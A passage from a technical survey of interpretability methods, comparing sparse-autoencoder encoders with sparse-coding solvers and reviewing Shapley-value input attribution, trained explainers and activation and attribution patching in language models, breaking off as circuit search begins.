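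Smith also compared the two sets of coefficients for one interpretable feature, using an SAE with about 40 active features. The encoder and the solver agreed closely where the feature was strong, but their values were barely correlated where it was weak. Part of the difference arises because SAE encoders produce many tiny coefficients, while gradient pursuit tends to give a feature a sizeable coefficient or none. Smith inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but could not tell whether the weak activations were noise or real features that the methods detected differently.

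A commenter on the update suspected that the solver's advantage came mostly from uninterpretable adjustments at these low levels. They proposed setting every coefficient below some threshold to zero in both codes and comparing them again. This check takes almost no effort and is worth including in any swap test on a real model.

Mendoza-Smith measured the gain on two newer language models, using orthogonal matching pursuit with 64 active features. The tests covered expander dictionaries, in which each direction has only a few non-zero entries, and small dense dictionaries with as many learned values as some of the expander dictionaries. The table gives the loss recovered at layer 12, averaged over three training runs.

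| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, solver | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 directions, 7 non-zero entries each | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 16,384 directions, 30 non-zero entries each | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 16,384 directions, 102 non-zero entries each | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 240 dense directions | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
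| 816 dense directions | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The solver gained 0.073 and 0.118 on the most compressed dictionaries but less than 0.01 on the small dense ones. This roughly fits the geometry. Activations in these models have 2,048 dimensions, so 240 or 816 directions can all be linearly independent. A linear encoder can then undo most of their overlap, but it cannot do this for 16,384 directions. The contrast is probably also larger because the expander SAEs have tied encoders, while the dense SAEs learn separate encoder weights. Some of the large gain may therefore come from a weak encoder design rather than from one-pass prediction itself.

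Replacing the encoders with the solver also changed a comparison between dictionaries. With their own encoders, the 240 dense directions beat the expander dictionary with 30 entries per direction by 0.060 on Llama and 0.012 on Qwen. With the solver on both, the dense directions led by only 0.007 on Llama and trailed by 0.005 on Qwen. A ranking of dictionaries by their SAEs' scores therefore also reflects differences between the encoders.

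Even so, the solver did not make up for compression. A full-size dense SAE with its ordinary encoder recovered 0.983 of the loss on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama, well above any solver result in the table.

### Recovery of the true features

All these gains are gains in reconstruction. To find out whether solvers also recover the right features, researchers have turned to synthetic data.

O'Neill and colleagues used a small problem with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They first trained the encoders on the true codes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with at least one extra layer, reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's single layer, and the gap grew in a larger problem with 1,000 features. They then supplied the true dictionary but not the codes. The MLP beat the SAE encoder by almost 10%, and a solver that started from the encoder's output did best.

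When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, a solver applied to the SAE's dictionary lost its advantage, ending with about the same MCC as the SAE encoder. Full sparse coding, which also uses the solver during dictionary learning, did over 10% better on the codes and about 10% better on the directions. So the solver helped when it was given the correct dictionary or used in learning one, but not when it was applied to a dictionary an SAE had already learned. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they used a simple solver on the SAE's dictionary rather than matching pursuit, so they may have underestimated how well a solver can perform there.

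Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a larger problem, with 50 to 10,000 features and ten active at a time. They also made it harder by withholding some combinations of features from training. When the first feature was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. The researchers used a logistic classifier on each method's codes to tell whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. An encoder that had learned to infer the first feature from the features that usually accompanied it in training would fail.

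With the true dictionary, FISTA classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size, so the problem was solvable. The paper's results section reports an MCC of at least 0.95 for the codes FISTA recovered, while its conclusion reports at least 0.83. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison, because the SAEs' encoders reached an MCC of only roughly 0.15 to 0.4. FISTA scored in about the same range when it used the SAEs' learned dictionaries, from either a cold or a warm start.

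The learned directions explain why, since their average cosine similarity with the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35 with 5,000 features. A ReLU SAE also selected features poorly, activating about 120 where ten were truly active, and fewer than 1% of those it chose were right. Refitting the coefficients on the SAE's chosen features made the codes worse, because a least-squares fit cannot help when the features are wrong.

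Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck and that swapping the encoder does not help. The second claim is slightly too strong, because with the best λ and 5,000 features, the solver raised the MCC from about 0.25 to about 0.4 for some SAE types. This was still far below the 0.95 reached with the true dictionary.

They also report an exception for TopK SAEs in small problems. With 100 features, a TopK SAE learned directions with a cosine similarity of 0.93 and reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. But TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 in another of their experiments with 100 features, so it is unclear how reliable the exception is.

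A larger encoder still failed on new combinations of features. In the three-feature example from the first section, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The larger encoder recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it mapped every activation from the new combination onto features that had appeared together in training. O'Neill and colleagues drew their test data from the same distribution as their training data, so the advantage of their larger encoders may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

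### How the results fit together

These findings seem to conflict, since solvers helped in some studies and not in others. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the swap on SAE dictionaries of very different quality and measured both reconstruction and recovery. The study trained SAEs on a million synthetic activations, each with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, and then recomputed the codes with FISTA. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the encoder's result followed by the solver's.

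| SAE | Features | Similarity to true directions | MCC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 0.659 → 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 → 0.962 | 0.633 → 0.872 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.268 → 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 | 0.812 → 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 → 0.669 | 0.646 → 0.699 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 → 0.048 | 0.403 → 0.427 |

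When the directions were nearly right, the encoder caused most of the remaining error and the solver removed most of it, but the solver recovered almost nothing when the directions were wrong. The clearest case is the TopK SAE with 9,216 features. The solver explained more of its variance with the same number of active features, which would look like a success if only reconstruction were measured, but the MCC stayed at 0.048.

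The studies disagree less than they appear to. Smith and Mendoza-Smith measured reconstruction, which a solver can improve even on a bad dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured recovery, mostly on dictionaries whose directions were far from the true ones.

The remaining question is whether a good dictionary can be learned at scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried classical dictionary learning, using FISTA as the solver. It did well up to 500 features, with 92% accuracy on new combinations compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. At 10,000 features, its MCC fell to about 0.3.

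A shortage of data probably explains much of this failure. The experiment used 5,000 training activations, each with ten of the 10,000 features active, so each feature appeared only about five times. In a problem with 100 features, the same method's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 activations to 0.98 with 1,000, where each feature appeared about 100 times. The SAEs hardly improved even with 100,000 activations, and one type got worse.

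In Choi and colleagues' largest problem with equally common features, each feature appeared about 4,900 times. Their own dictionary-learning method recovered both the directions and the codes almost perfectly at 12,288 features. The method runs FISTA on every activation during training. It also refits the chosen coefficients without the L1 penalty and adds a second penalty to discourage features that are active together from having nearly the same direction.

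Both steps mattered on real activations from the language model Pythia-160M, where plain sparse coding left 9,767 of 12,288 features permanently inactive. Refitting reactivated all of them and raised the variance explained from 0.69 to 0.92, but it left 3,191 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed. SAEs trained on the same million synthetic activations failed at the largest sizes, so more data alone would not have fixed the failure.

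Classical dictionary learning can start from a trained SAE's directions instead of a random dictionary. In the 100-feature problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started from a TopK SAE's directions and reached an MCC of 0.94 within five rounds of updates, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. The advantage disappeared at 5,000 features, where neither start led to a good dictionary.

### When the true features are unknown

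The last line of the swap test is unavailable for a real language model, and good reconstruction is a poor substitute for it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes synthetic tests in which three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features.

A better substitute is to train the dictionary several times from different random starts and compare the directions. In the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs correlated with how well the runs recovered the true values, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. If two runs disagree about most directions, at least one must be wrong about many, and a solver is unlikely to help. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs can make the same mistake, such as blending the same pair of correlated features.

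On four real vision and language models, Choi and colleagues' method gave more consistent results across runs than SAEs did. The average similarity between directions from different runs was 0.84, and the MCC between their codes was 0.78. These scores are 1.9% and 13.3% higher, respectively, than those of the best SAE method on each measure. The models are small, and the agreement is lower than in the synthetic tests.

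One can also check whether the codes are useful for some task. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on eight text datasets, using codes from an SAE, codes from classical dictionary learning with FISTA, or the raw activations. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs.

| Target model | Raw activations | SAE codes | FISTA codes, with their own dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
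| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

The FISTA codes beat the raw activations by 0.17 percentage points on both models. On Pythia-70M, with about 1,000 test examples per dataset, that is about 14 extra correct answers out of 8,000. The lead over SAE codes on Gemma-2-2B is larger, averaging 1.2 points and in the same direction on all eight datasets. But the two methods used different dictionaries, so this was not a swap test and cannot separate the solver's contribution from the dictionary's. It also did not test new combinations of features, because no public dataset withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. It is therefore still untested whether the failure on new combinations occurs in real language models.

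### Features the target model does not use

Even a code that reconstructs the activation perfectly may include features that the target model cannot access, as Bricken and colleagues worried. This can happen during training, if the solver shapes a dictionary around patterns that only the solver can exploit. It can also happen later, if the solver activates a direction that the model ignores in that context.

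Lewis Smith took this concern seriously in the update from Conmy and Nanda, but replied that it applies much less to inference-time optimisation, because the dictionary still comes from an SAE with a simple encoder. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about training, but a weaker one to the worry about use, since the solver still determines which directions are active. Its results differed from the encoder's mainly among weak features, where it is hardest to tell which result is right. Better loss recovered is some reassurance, because it shows that the later layers work better with the solver's reconstruction. But it measures the reconstruction as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any single feature. Smith did not recommend replacing SAE encoders without a more detailed study of interpretability.

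*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides direct evidence that the problem can occur in training. It tested SAEs on large synthetic datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. Matching-pursuit SAEs improved their reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features and did not learn the true features. This supports Smith's decision to keep a dictionary that an ordinary SAE had learned.

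O'Neill and colleagues think restricting encoders to simple ones goes too far. A transformer layer receives the result of many rounds of attention and other nonlinear computation, so they see little reason to assume that features must be readable in one linear step. To test whether stronger encoders produce less interpretable features, they trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small: an SAE, an encoder with an added hidden layer, and an iterative solver that ran 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o described 500 random features from each method based on their strongest activations, and a second copy used each description to predict which new examples would activate the feature.

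The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for both the SAE and the solver, and 0.83 for the larger encoder. The more powerful encoding methods therefore did not make features less interpretable, though the solver brought no improvement over the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the solver's result to poor tuning. The solver also used about 19 active features per activation, compared with 36 for the SAE. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the scores reflect both the dictionary directions and the encoder. More importantly, the scores don't show whether the model uses a feature, because a feature can have a clear description and still have no effect on the model.

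Intervention tests are more direct, because they change a feature and observe the model's output. Vafaii and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark that rewards changing one attribute the model represents while leaving others alone. On Gemma-2-2B, their iterative method scored 0.827 with its own learned dictionary of 524,288 features, while the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of text scored 0.748. If strong inference mainly found features that the model ignores, the iterative method should have scored lower. However, another iterative method in the same comparison scored only 0.685, so how the dictionary is learned appears to matter at least as much as iteration.

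A swap test keeps the dictionary fixed, and the evidence from that setting is mixed. Vafaii and colleagues summarise experiments by Sun and colleagues (2026), in which extra solver steps on an SAE's dictionary improved reconstruction but barely changed how well the codes predicted concepts. On Pythia-160M, though, codes from a solver generally did better in intervention tests. Before relying on a weak feature that only the solver finds, a user should therefore intervene on it in the target model and check that the output changes.

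## Attributing one output to its inputs

Attribution scores how much each input contributed to a particular output, which a sparse code does not explain. The inputs may be words, sentences or patches of an image, and a single number, such as the log-probability of the model's answer, represents the output. Below, v(S) is that number when the model receives only the inputs in the set S, minus the number when it receives no inputs.

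### The Shapley value

The simplest score is leave-one-out, the drop in v after removing one input from the full set. It works badly when inputs duplicate each other. If two sentences in a prompt both contain the answer, removing either one leaves v unchanged, so both score zero.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, gives each of these sentences half the credit. One adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and an input's score is the average increase in v when it joins. For n inputs, this is

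φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose there are three inputs. Input 1 alone is worth 2, input 2 alone is worth 0, the two together are worth 6, and input 3 never adds anything.

| Order | Input 1 adds | Input 2 adds | Input 3 adds |
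|---|---|---|---|
| 1 before 2 (three orders) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 before 1 (three orders) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, the Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The values add up to 6, the worth of the full input. The leave-one-out scores are 6, 4 and 0, which add up to 10 because they count the joint effect of inputs 1 and 2 twice.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) restates Shapley's proof that only Shapley values have all four of the following properties: the scores add up to the total (efficiency), interchangeable inputs get the same score (symmetry), an input that never matters gets a score of zero (dummy), and an input's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each game (linearity).

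These properties do not define what it means to remove an input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of removing image patches and words from a vision-language model's input, such as blocking attention to them, blurring the patches or painting them black. The choice of method hardly changed how 100 questions ranked on a summary of their scores, but the average of that summary ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 across methods. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same removal method.

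Exact computation requires calculating v for every subset of the n inputs, which takes 2ⁿ evaluations of the target model. Three inputs require 8 evaluations and 20 require 1,048,576, so exact computation is infeasible for a prompt of ordinary length.

### Sampling one case at a time

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over m random ones.

```
permutation_sampling(v, n, m):
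    φ = 0
    repeat m times:
        S = {};  before = 0
        for i in a random order of the n inputs:
            add i to S
            after = v(S)
            φ_i = φ_i + (after − before) / m
            before = after
    return φ
```

The estimate is unbiased (right on average), and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. In the example, input 1 adds 2 or 6 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is then 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.1 after 400. Running each order together with its reverse often reduces the error. In the example, input 1 adds 2 in one order of each pair and 6 in the other, so a single pair gives the exact answer. In general, pairing removes the error from interactions between two inputs, but not all of the error from interactions among larger groups.

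KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the scores as coefficients in a regression. It draws random subsets and solves

minimise over φ:  Σ ( v(S) − Σ φᵢ )²,  with all the φᵢ adding up to v(all inputs)

where the outer sum runs over the sampled subsets and the inner one over the inputs in S. A subset of size s comes up with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), which favours very small and very large subsets. With all subsets included, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. In the example, the scores 4, 2 and 0 misjudge v by 2 on four of the six subsets, but no other scores that add up to 6 fit better. Each evaluation helps to estimate every score, so KernelSHAP needs few samples when the inputs contribute almost independently.

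When inputs interact, a more flexible model can account for much of the variation. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a function f, often a set of decision trees, to the sampled values of v for one case. They compute the Shapley values of f exactly, which is fast for trees, and use sampling only to estimate those of the difference v − f. Shapley values are linear, so adding the two results gives an estimate of those of v. In their tests, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling and up to 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP. The trees need enough data, though, and KernelSHAP did better when evaluations were scarce.

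*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) also fits trees to a language model's outputs on masked inputs, but uses them to find groups of inputs that act together. It reconstructed the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs separately, and used a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, SPEX.

For some purposes leave-one-out scores are enough, and these normally take one evaluation per token. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all of them with a number of evaluations that does not depend on the length of the prompt. They give each token a weight from 0 (present) to 1 (removed) and treat the output as a smooth function of these weights. One backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the first-order effect of removing each token. Differentiating the gradient along random directions estimates the higher-order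 effects.

The method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations to reach an error of ε. Liaw and colleagues proved that no algorithm with the same access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the guarantee holds only if the higher-order effects shrink quickly. The researchers found shrinkage consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.

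### When to stop sampling

Users usually want to know which inputs matter most, so the error in the difference between two scores is more useful than the error in either score. Permutation sampling makes that error easy to estimate, because each order gives its own value for the difference. In the example, input 1 adds either 2 less or 6 more than input 2. The mean difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so it takes 16 orders before the difference is twice its standard error. One can stop when every difference that affects the conclusion passes this test, or when the remaining differences are too small to matter. One should set a minimum number of orders in advance, because the first few can happen to give similar values and make the error look small. With KernelSHAP, one can run several independent batches and measure how much their scores vary.

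Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* that when Shapley values are estimated with the small sample sizes common in practice, the top-ranked features often overlap little from one random seed to the next, especially for long texts.

A language model that samples its answers adds a second source of randomness. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), storing one answer for each subset and reusing it preserves the four properties but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per subset gives a more stable estimate of typical behaviour, but it takes more computation, and the scores may no longer add up exactly.

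### Searching for the part that matters

Mask optimisation replaces the average over subsets with a search for one good subset. Each input gets a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and gradient descent adjusts these values for the case at hand. Fong and Vedaldi proposed an influential version for image classifiers in 2017. To find the smallest part that preserves the output, one solves

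minimise over m:  loss(output on the masked input) + λ Σ mᵢ

where the loss measures the departure from the original output and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small part. To find the smallest part whose removal destroys the output, one instead rewards departure from the original and penalises the amount removed.

The two searches can give different answers. In the three-input example, preserving the output requires inputs 1 and 2, but removing input 1 alone destroys it. When two sentences each contain the answer, the preserving search keeps one arbitrarily and does not show that the other would also have worked.

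A more serious problem is that the search can find artefacts. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that masked inputs come from a different distribution than the model's training data, so nobody knows what the model should return for them. Sampling has the same weakness, but it averages over random subsets, whereas an optimiser searches for masks that have an extreme effect. If it can set the mask's value separately at every pixel, it may find scattered dots that change the output as an adversarial example would, without covering anything the model normally relies on.

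Masking large patches instead of pixels, or penalising ragged masks, leaves the search fewer ways to do this. A further check is to apply the finished mask with a different filling, such as a blur if the search used grey. If the effect disappears, the mask probably exploited the filling.

### Training a network to select or score inputs

L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains two networks together. The selector chooses a fixed number of inputs in a single pass, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target model's output from those inputs alone. *Learning to Explain* (2018) reported that L2X was better than per-case methods such as SHAP and LIME at finding the relevant inputs on two of four synthetic problems.

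Training the two networks together has a serious flaw, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed on handwritten digits. With a selector limited to one pixel per image, L2X still classified 96% of the digits correctly, although a single pixel's value contains almost no information about the digit. The selector had learned to recognise the digit itself and encode its answer in the position of the pixel it chose, without showing any of the evidence for that answer, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

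They also proved that a selector trained this way omits inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. For example, a blood test might decide whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is informative. The selector can choose the right one and leave out the blood test, because the choice already reveals the blood test's result. To prevent this, they train the predictor first, on randomly masked inputs, so that it cannot learn a code from the selector.

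FastSHAP avoids a learned selector altogether. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, kept KernelSHAP's regression but replaced the separate coefficients for each case with the output of one network:

minimise over θ:  average over x and S of ( vₓ(S) − Σ φᵢ(x; θ) )²

Here x is an input to the target model, θ is the network's weights, and the inner sum again runs over the inputs in S. Each training step draws an example and some subsets, evaluates v on them, and adjusts the network to predict those values better. The network's scores may not add up to the total. Dividing the difference equally among the inputs corrects this and never makes the scores less accurate overall. Training doesn't require computing any Shapley values, and a sufficiently flexible network with enough data would learn the exact ones.

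On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per case to match a single FastSHAP pass, and permutation sampling with reversed pairs needed 200 to 500. On small colour photographs, FastSHAP took 11.6 hours to train and then explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 7.7 hours with the same method of removal. The image explanations were of mixed quality. Removing the regions FastSHAP ranked highest reduced the classifier's accuracy more, but keeping only those regions preserved it less well.

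### Training on noisy estimates

An alternative is to train the network to predict Shapley values that a sampler has already computed. Accurate labels require a lot of computation, but *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels, which require less, can be enough.

The example shows why. Suppose the label for input 1 comes from a single random order, so that it is 2 half the time and 6 the other half. If the network predicts a, its average squared error is

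½(a − 2)² + ½(a − 6)² = (a − 4)² + 4

The noise adds 4 to the error whatever the network predicts, so the best prediction is still the true value, 4. Noise therefore slows training without changing what the network should learn. Bias in the labels does change this, because if they averaged 5, the best prediction would be 5, and no amount of data would correct it. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator whose labels produced a poor explainer.

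In practice each training example has only one noisy label, so a trained explainer averages across similar examples. It can therefore be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, but it is likely to be less accurate on an unusual input, which has few similar training examples.

Covert and colleagues also compared the two approaches at equal compute, using an image classifier with 196 patches as inputs. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image. The trained explainer's labels used 2,257 samples per image, and the remaining compute went to training it. The explainer had lower error than KernelSHAP for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. With only 512 samples per label, its predictions were far more accurate than the labels.

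This is good evidence for amortisation when there are many similar cases to explain. The main comparison tested the explainer on the same images used to produce its training labels, although it also did well on new images from the same collection. Covert and colleagues caution that training could fail if the labels are very noisy, and that it is hard to tell in advance how much compute the labels need.

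### Trained explainers for language models

The first trained explainers for text worked on classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained one on carefully sampled Shapley values and reported speedups of up to 60 times. Its scores also no longer varied with the random seed, but they can still be wrong, since a trained network repeats the same error each time it is given the same text.

More recent work covers models that generate text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from attention weights, which record how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. The average of these weights over all heads is an unreliable measure of a token's influence, because heads do different things. For example, when the model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's field goals, one head attended to the three distances in the answer, while two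 others attended to apparently irrelevant text.

Their method, AT2, therefore learns one coefficient for each head. A sentence's score is the sum, over all heads, of the coefficient times the attention from the answer to the sentence. To learn the coefficients, they remove random parts of the context in a set of training examples and fit the scores to the changes in the answer's probability. New examples then require no removals, because the model computes its attention weights anyway. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every example, with several times less computation. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, AT2 learns only 1,024 coefficients, so it can memorise little of the training examples. But it cannot detect an influence that the attention weights do not reflect.

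Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a more flexible explainer, Seq2SHAP, to measure how strongly each word and image region pushes a vision-language model towards the answer it would give without the image. The explainer takes the target model's middle-layer activations and predicts a Shapley value for each word and region. They combined these values into one score per question and compared it with the score from KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples.

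| Method | Seconds per question | Runs of the target model | Correlation, familiar dataset | Correlation, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 samples | 23.37 | 1,500 | reference | reference |
| KernelSHAP, 850 samples | 13.42 | 850 | 0.9990 | 0.9988 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 3.30 | 200 | 0.9955 | 0.9940 |
| Seq2SHAP | 0.13 | 2 | 0.9914 | 0.9887 |

These high correlations do not establish that the values for single words and regions are right, because the correlations concern the combined score, which is part of what the training objective rewards. Even by this measure, 200 samples came slightly closer to the reference. The times exclude the preparation of the training labels, which took more than 4.6 million runs of the target model.

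The new dataset is only a mild test of unfamiliar inputs, because its yes/no questions are about photographs from a collection that also supplied training images. Some checks on individual values were more encouraging. Inputs that hardly affected the answer received values about as close to zero as those KernelSHAP gave them. Nearly interchangeable inputs received more similar values than KernelSHAP gave them, though sampling noise in KernelSHAP may partly explain this difference.

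### Refining a trained estimate with sampling

The two approaches make different kinds of errors, so combining them can reduce both. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, used a weighted average:

combined score = λ · trained estimate + (1 − λ) · sampled estimate

If the trained estimate is off by b and the sampled one is unbiased with variance σ², the best weight on the trained estimate is λ = σ² / (σ² + b²). Suppose the true value is 4, the explainer predicts 5, and four random orders give a sampled estimate with variance 1. The best λ is one half, and the expected squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for either estimate alone. In practice b is unknown, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues group inputs by the explainer's uncertainty and fit λ for each group on separate calibration data.

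To save computation, they sample only where the explainer is likely to be wrong. They tried two ways of identifying those inputs, measuring disagreement among 20 explainers trained from different random seeds and training another network to predict the explainer's error. On a classifier of restaurant reviews, the explainer's mean squared error was 0.11 overall but below 0.07 on the half of the inputs where it seemed most reliable. On a classifier of toxic text, the figures were 0.032 and 0.007.

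One review began "Better than most chain pizza", and the classifier labelled it negative. The accurate Shapley values highlighted "not amazing", but the trained explainer missed that phrase and wrongly highlighted "Better than". Combining the explainer with sampling restored "not amazing" and reduced the error on this review from 0.31 to 0.07. On the toxic-text data, sampling alone was less accurate than the explainer, but the combination was more accurate than either.

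Starting the sampler from the trained scores, as one can start a sparse solver from an encoder's output, makes no difference for permutation sampling or KernelSHAP. If one subtracts the trained scores from v, samples the remainder and adds the scores back, they cancel exactly. They do not cancel in the correction that Witter and colleagues use, where f(S) could be the sum of the trained scores for the inputs in S. The corrected estimate would stay unbiased, whereas the weighted average keeps a share λ of the explainer's error.

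The warning signs are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where they are most needed. Twenty explainers trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer for such an input, and a network that predicts errors has also been trained only on familiar inputs. The scores will look as smooth and plausible as usual. Sampling with too few evaluations is easier to detect, because a second run with another seed gives different scores. Anyone who uses a trained explainer on new kinds of input should therefore also run a sampler on a random selection of them, with enough evaluations for its scores to settle, and compare the results.

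## Tracing one output to internal components

Scores for words or image regions do not show what the target model does between its input and its output. Researchers can study this by intervening on the model's components. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, a set of neurons that processes each token's activation separately. Activation patching measures how much one of these components contributes to a particular output.

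The method needs two similar prompts with different answers. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and a second with Beijing instead. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the first prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt and lets the later layers recompute. The component's effect is the resulting change in v, the number that represents the output. Often, v is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, here "Spain" and "China".

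The replacement value comes from a real run of the model, so it is less artificial than a blank or a row of zeros. Even so, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using a different output measure or altering the prompt in a different way can lead to different interpretations. The direction of the swap also changes what is tested. Putting the Beijing value into the Barcelona run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer "Spain", while the reverse swap tests whether it is enough to restore that answer.

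Patching one component at a time gives a leave-one-out score, which, unlike a Shapley value, assigns little importance to components that duplicate each other. Later components may also compensate for the change, which makes the patched component look less important than it is.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so patching every head takes 144 extra forward passes (runs of the model) for each prompt pair, or 14,400 for a hundred pairs. This is practical for such a small model. But Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, when each neuron at each token of a 1,024-token prompt is a separate component.

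### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the first and second prompts, and g is the gradient of v with respect to a on the first prompt. Two forward passes compute a and a′, and one backward pass computes g for every component at once.

The estimate is exact only if v changes linearly between a and a′. Suppose v = max(a, 0), with a = −1 and a′ = 2. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Going from 2 to −1 instead, the true effect is −2, but the gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimate is −3. Attention heads can cause the same problem. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a tiny change barely alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change might shift the weight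 to a different token.

Averaging the gradient over points between a and a′ reduces this error, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains for a variant called EAP-IG. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. The average gradient of 2/3 multiplied by the distance of 3 gives the correct effect, 2.

Cancellation is another source of error. Suppose a component raises v by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 11%, the two parts almost cancel and the component seems to have almost no effect. Kramár and colleagues counter this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the sizes of the estimates. They also recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. On a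 12-billion-parameter model, both changes reduced the number of important components the estimate missed.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the basic estimate with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Errors on factual recall tests were among the largest, at 42% to 69%. They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, not to the component itself.

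Adding a second-order term, which measures how the gradient changes along the path, corrects the gradient estimate of a patching effect. If v = a² and the activation a moves from 1 to 3, the true change in v is 8. The gradient estimate is 4, and the second-order term adds the missing 4. Each corrected component needs at least one more backward pass. With the correction split into five smaller steps, the error on one GPT-2 task fell from 18% to 3%. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, it fell only from 69% to 64%, so the correction cannot replace real patching there.

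The gradient estimate seems to work better for small components, because replacing one of them changes less. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched single neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Their estimates' total error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, though this measure covers all neurons in a layer, not just the most important ones. By contrast, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one type of altered instruction, the estimate had the wrong sign. A user should therefore compare estimated and true effects on a sample of components before trusting the estimate on a new model.

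### Searching for a whole circuit

Measuring the effect of each component separately does not show how the components work together, so researchers search for a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour without the rest. They treat the model as a graph in which each connection carries one component's output to a later component.

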